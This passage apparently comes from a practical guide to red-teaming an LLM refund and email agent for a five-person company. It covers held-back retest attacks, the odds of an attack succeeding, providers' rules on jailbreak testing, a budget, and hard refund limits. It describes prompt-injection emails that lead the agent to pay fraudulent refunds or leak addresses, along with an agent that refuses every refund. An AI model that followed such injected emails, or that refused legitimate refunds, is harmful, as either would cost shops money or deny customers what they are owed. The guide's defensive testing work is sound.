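| 140 attacks that the repairers saw | 42 succeed | 0 | 0 |
| 60 attacks held back | 18 succeed | 16 | 1 |
| Overall success rate | 30% | 8% | 0.5% |

Results on the held-back attacks show that blocking prompts achieved almost nothing, despite the overall drop from 30% to 8%. Once the repairers have seen the held-back failures, the company needs new attacks for the next retest, and somebody else should write them. One of Ren and colleagues' participants said that testers who know how the developers trained a model attack it in predictable ways.

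The retest also has to be long enough. If an attack works one time in five, it has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row (0.8^3), but only about a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row. In Deep and colleagues' study, the defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked only fragments in 25 rounds, but failed in round 277. The company should also include ordinary customers' emails, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass any test that contained only attacks.

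The OWASP manual's advice to turn successful attacks into permanent tests is still sound. These tests show whether an old flaw has returned after retraining, but not how the agent handles new attacks.

### Providers' rules, customer data and old reports

Anthropic bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" and may suspend accounts that break this rule. Its policy allows security testing of systems that the tester owns, but that exception appears in the section on computer networks and doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks. A developer that builds on Claude should therefore get written permission before testing. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes a programme with a tier for authorised red-teaming, whose members must still follow the usage policy.

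OpenAI's *Safety best practices* encourages developers to red-team their applications, and its *Red teaming* points them to Promptfoo. But its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get round safety filters among the reasons for a warning. According to its *Safety checks*, repeated high-risk requests bring errors and a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A red-teaming scan should have its own identifier, because labelling requests by user helps OpenAI block one user instead of everyone.

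The five-person company runs its own target, but if it rents the attacker model and the judge, their provider will see the attacks. It could run the probes for dangerous content entirely on its own machine and use rented models for the refund tests, which contain little that would alarm a provider. Young left commercial guardrails out of the study because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so such terms also limit what the public knows.

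The company should remove addresses and order numbers, as well as names, from the old support emails it uses as tests. Before an outside firm sees anything, the company should ask how long the firm keeps data, who can read it, and whether the firm passes it to a model provider. Under OWASP's vendor criteria, buyers should expect specific answers.

Finally, a report describes only one version of the agent, so the company should rerun the tests of the refund tool's limits after changing that tool. It should repeat the refund and email attacks after changing the prompt, and the whole scan after the model is retrained. A developer that rents its model should choose a dated version if the provider offers one, so that the model doesn't change without notice.

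### The five-person company's year

This plan assumes the company retrains its model monthly, values its own time at $75 an hour and pays a tester $1,000 a day. Each monthly scan collects 5,000 replies from the whole agent and has a computing budget of $100.

| Task | Month | Own hours | Value of own time | Paid to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-modelling day | January | 40 | $3,000 | $200 |
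| Test copy, test ledger and limits in the refund tool | February | 48 | $3,600 | – |
| Scan of every release | Monthly | 48 | $3,600 | $1,200 |
| Five-day engagement on refunds and email | April | 16 | $1,200 | $5,000 |
| Sorting and fixing the findings | May | 40 | $3,000 | – |
| One-day retest | June | 4 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Total | | 196 | $14,700 | $7,400 |

The total cost is $22,100, two-thirds of which is for the company's own time. If the company bought the engagement without setting aside the 40 hours in May, it would get a report but make few repairs.

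On the threat-modelling day, all five people work out who might misuse the agent and how. The $200 pays an experienced shop clerk to join them. They list every way a stranger's text can reach the agent and what the agent can do in response, then rank the possible failures by cost. By evening they should have refund rules in writing and a named owner for each serious risk.

Each monthly scan takes four hours: one to run it and compare the results with last month's, two to read about 100 flagged replies, and one to read 50 real cases in which the agent refused a refund. The engagement is in April, well before the busy season, so that the company has time for a difficult repair. The tester keeps the held-back attacks until June.

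If money is short, the company should cut the engagement before it cuts February's work, because the limits reduce losses from attacks that no tester has found.

### Limiting the loss when an attack succeeds

Suppose the refund tool stops automatic payments once a shop has refunded $1,000 in a day and sends further requests to a person. An attacker sends one shop 1,000 emails over three days while nobody is watching, and each email that works earns $100.

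| Share of emails that succeed | Loss without a daily limit | Maximum loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $3,000 |

With the limit in place, the company knows the most that one shop can lose, even if it doesn't know the true attack success rate. The limit has to be in the payment code, with the running total in a database, and the agent must have no tool that can change either. Instructing the model to refund no more than $1,000 a day would not guarantee that maximum.

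However, one flaw could affect every customer at once. If the company serves 40 shops, the same attack could cost them $120,000 in three days. An overall limit of $5,000 a day would reduce that to $15,000.

Honest refunds also count towards the limits, so after Christmas a shop might reach $1,000 by noon, and the remaining customers would have to wait for a person. An attacker could also use up the limit to cause delays. The company can set each shop's limit a little above its busiest ordinary day and raise it by hand for the sales season.

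The developer can keep the agent from leaking customer addresses by leaving them out of the lookup tool's results, since the agent can answer most questions from an order's status alone. A spending limit doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects, so every refusal should include a way to reach a person.
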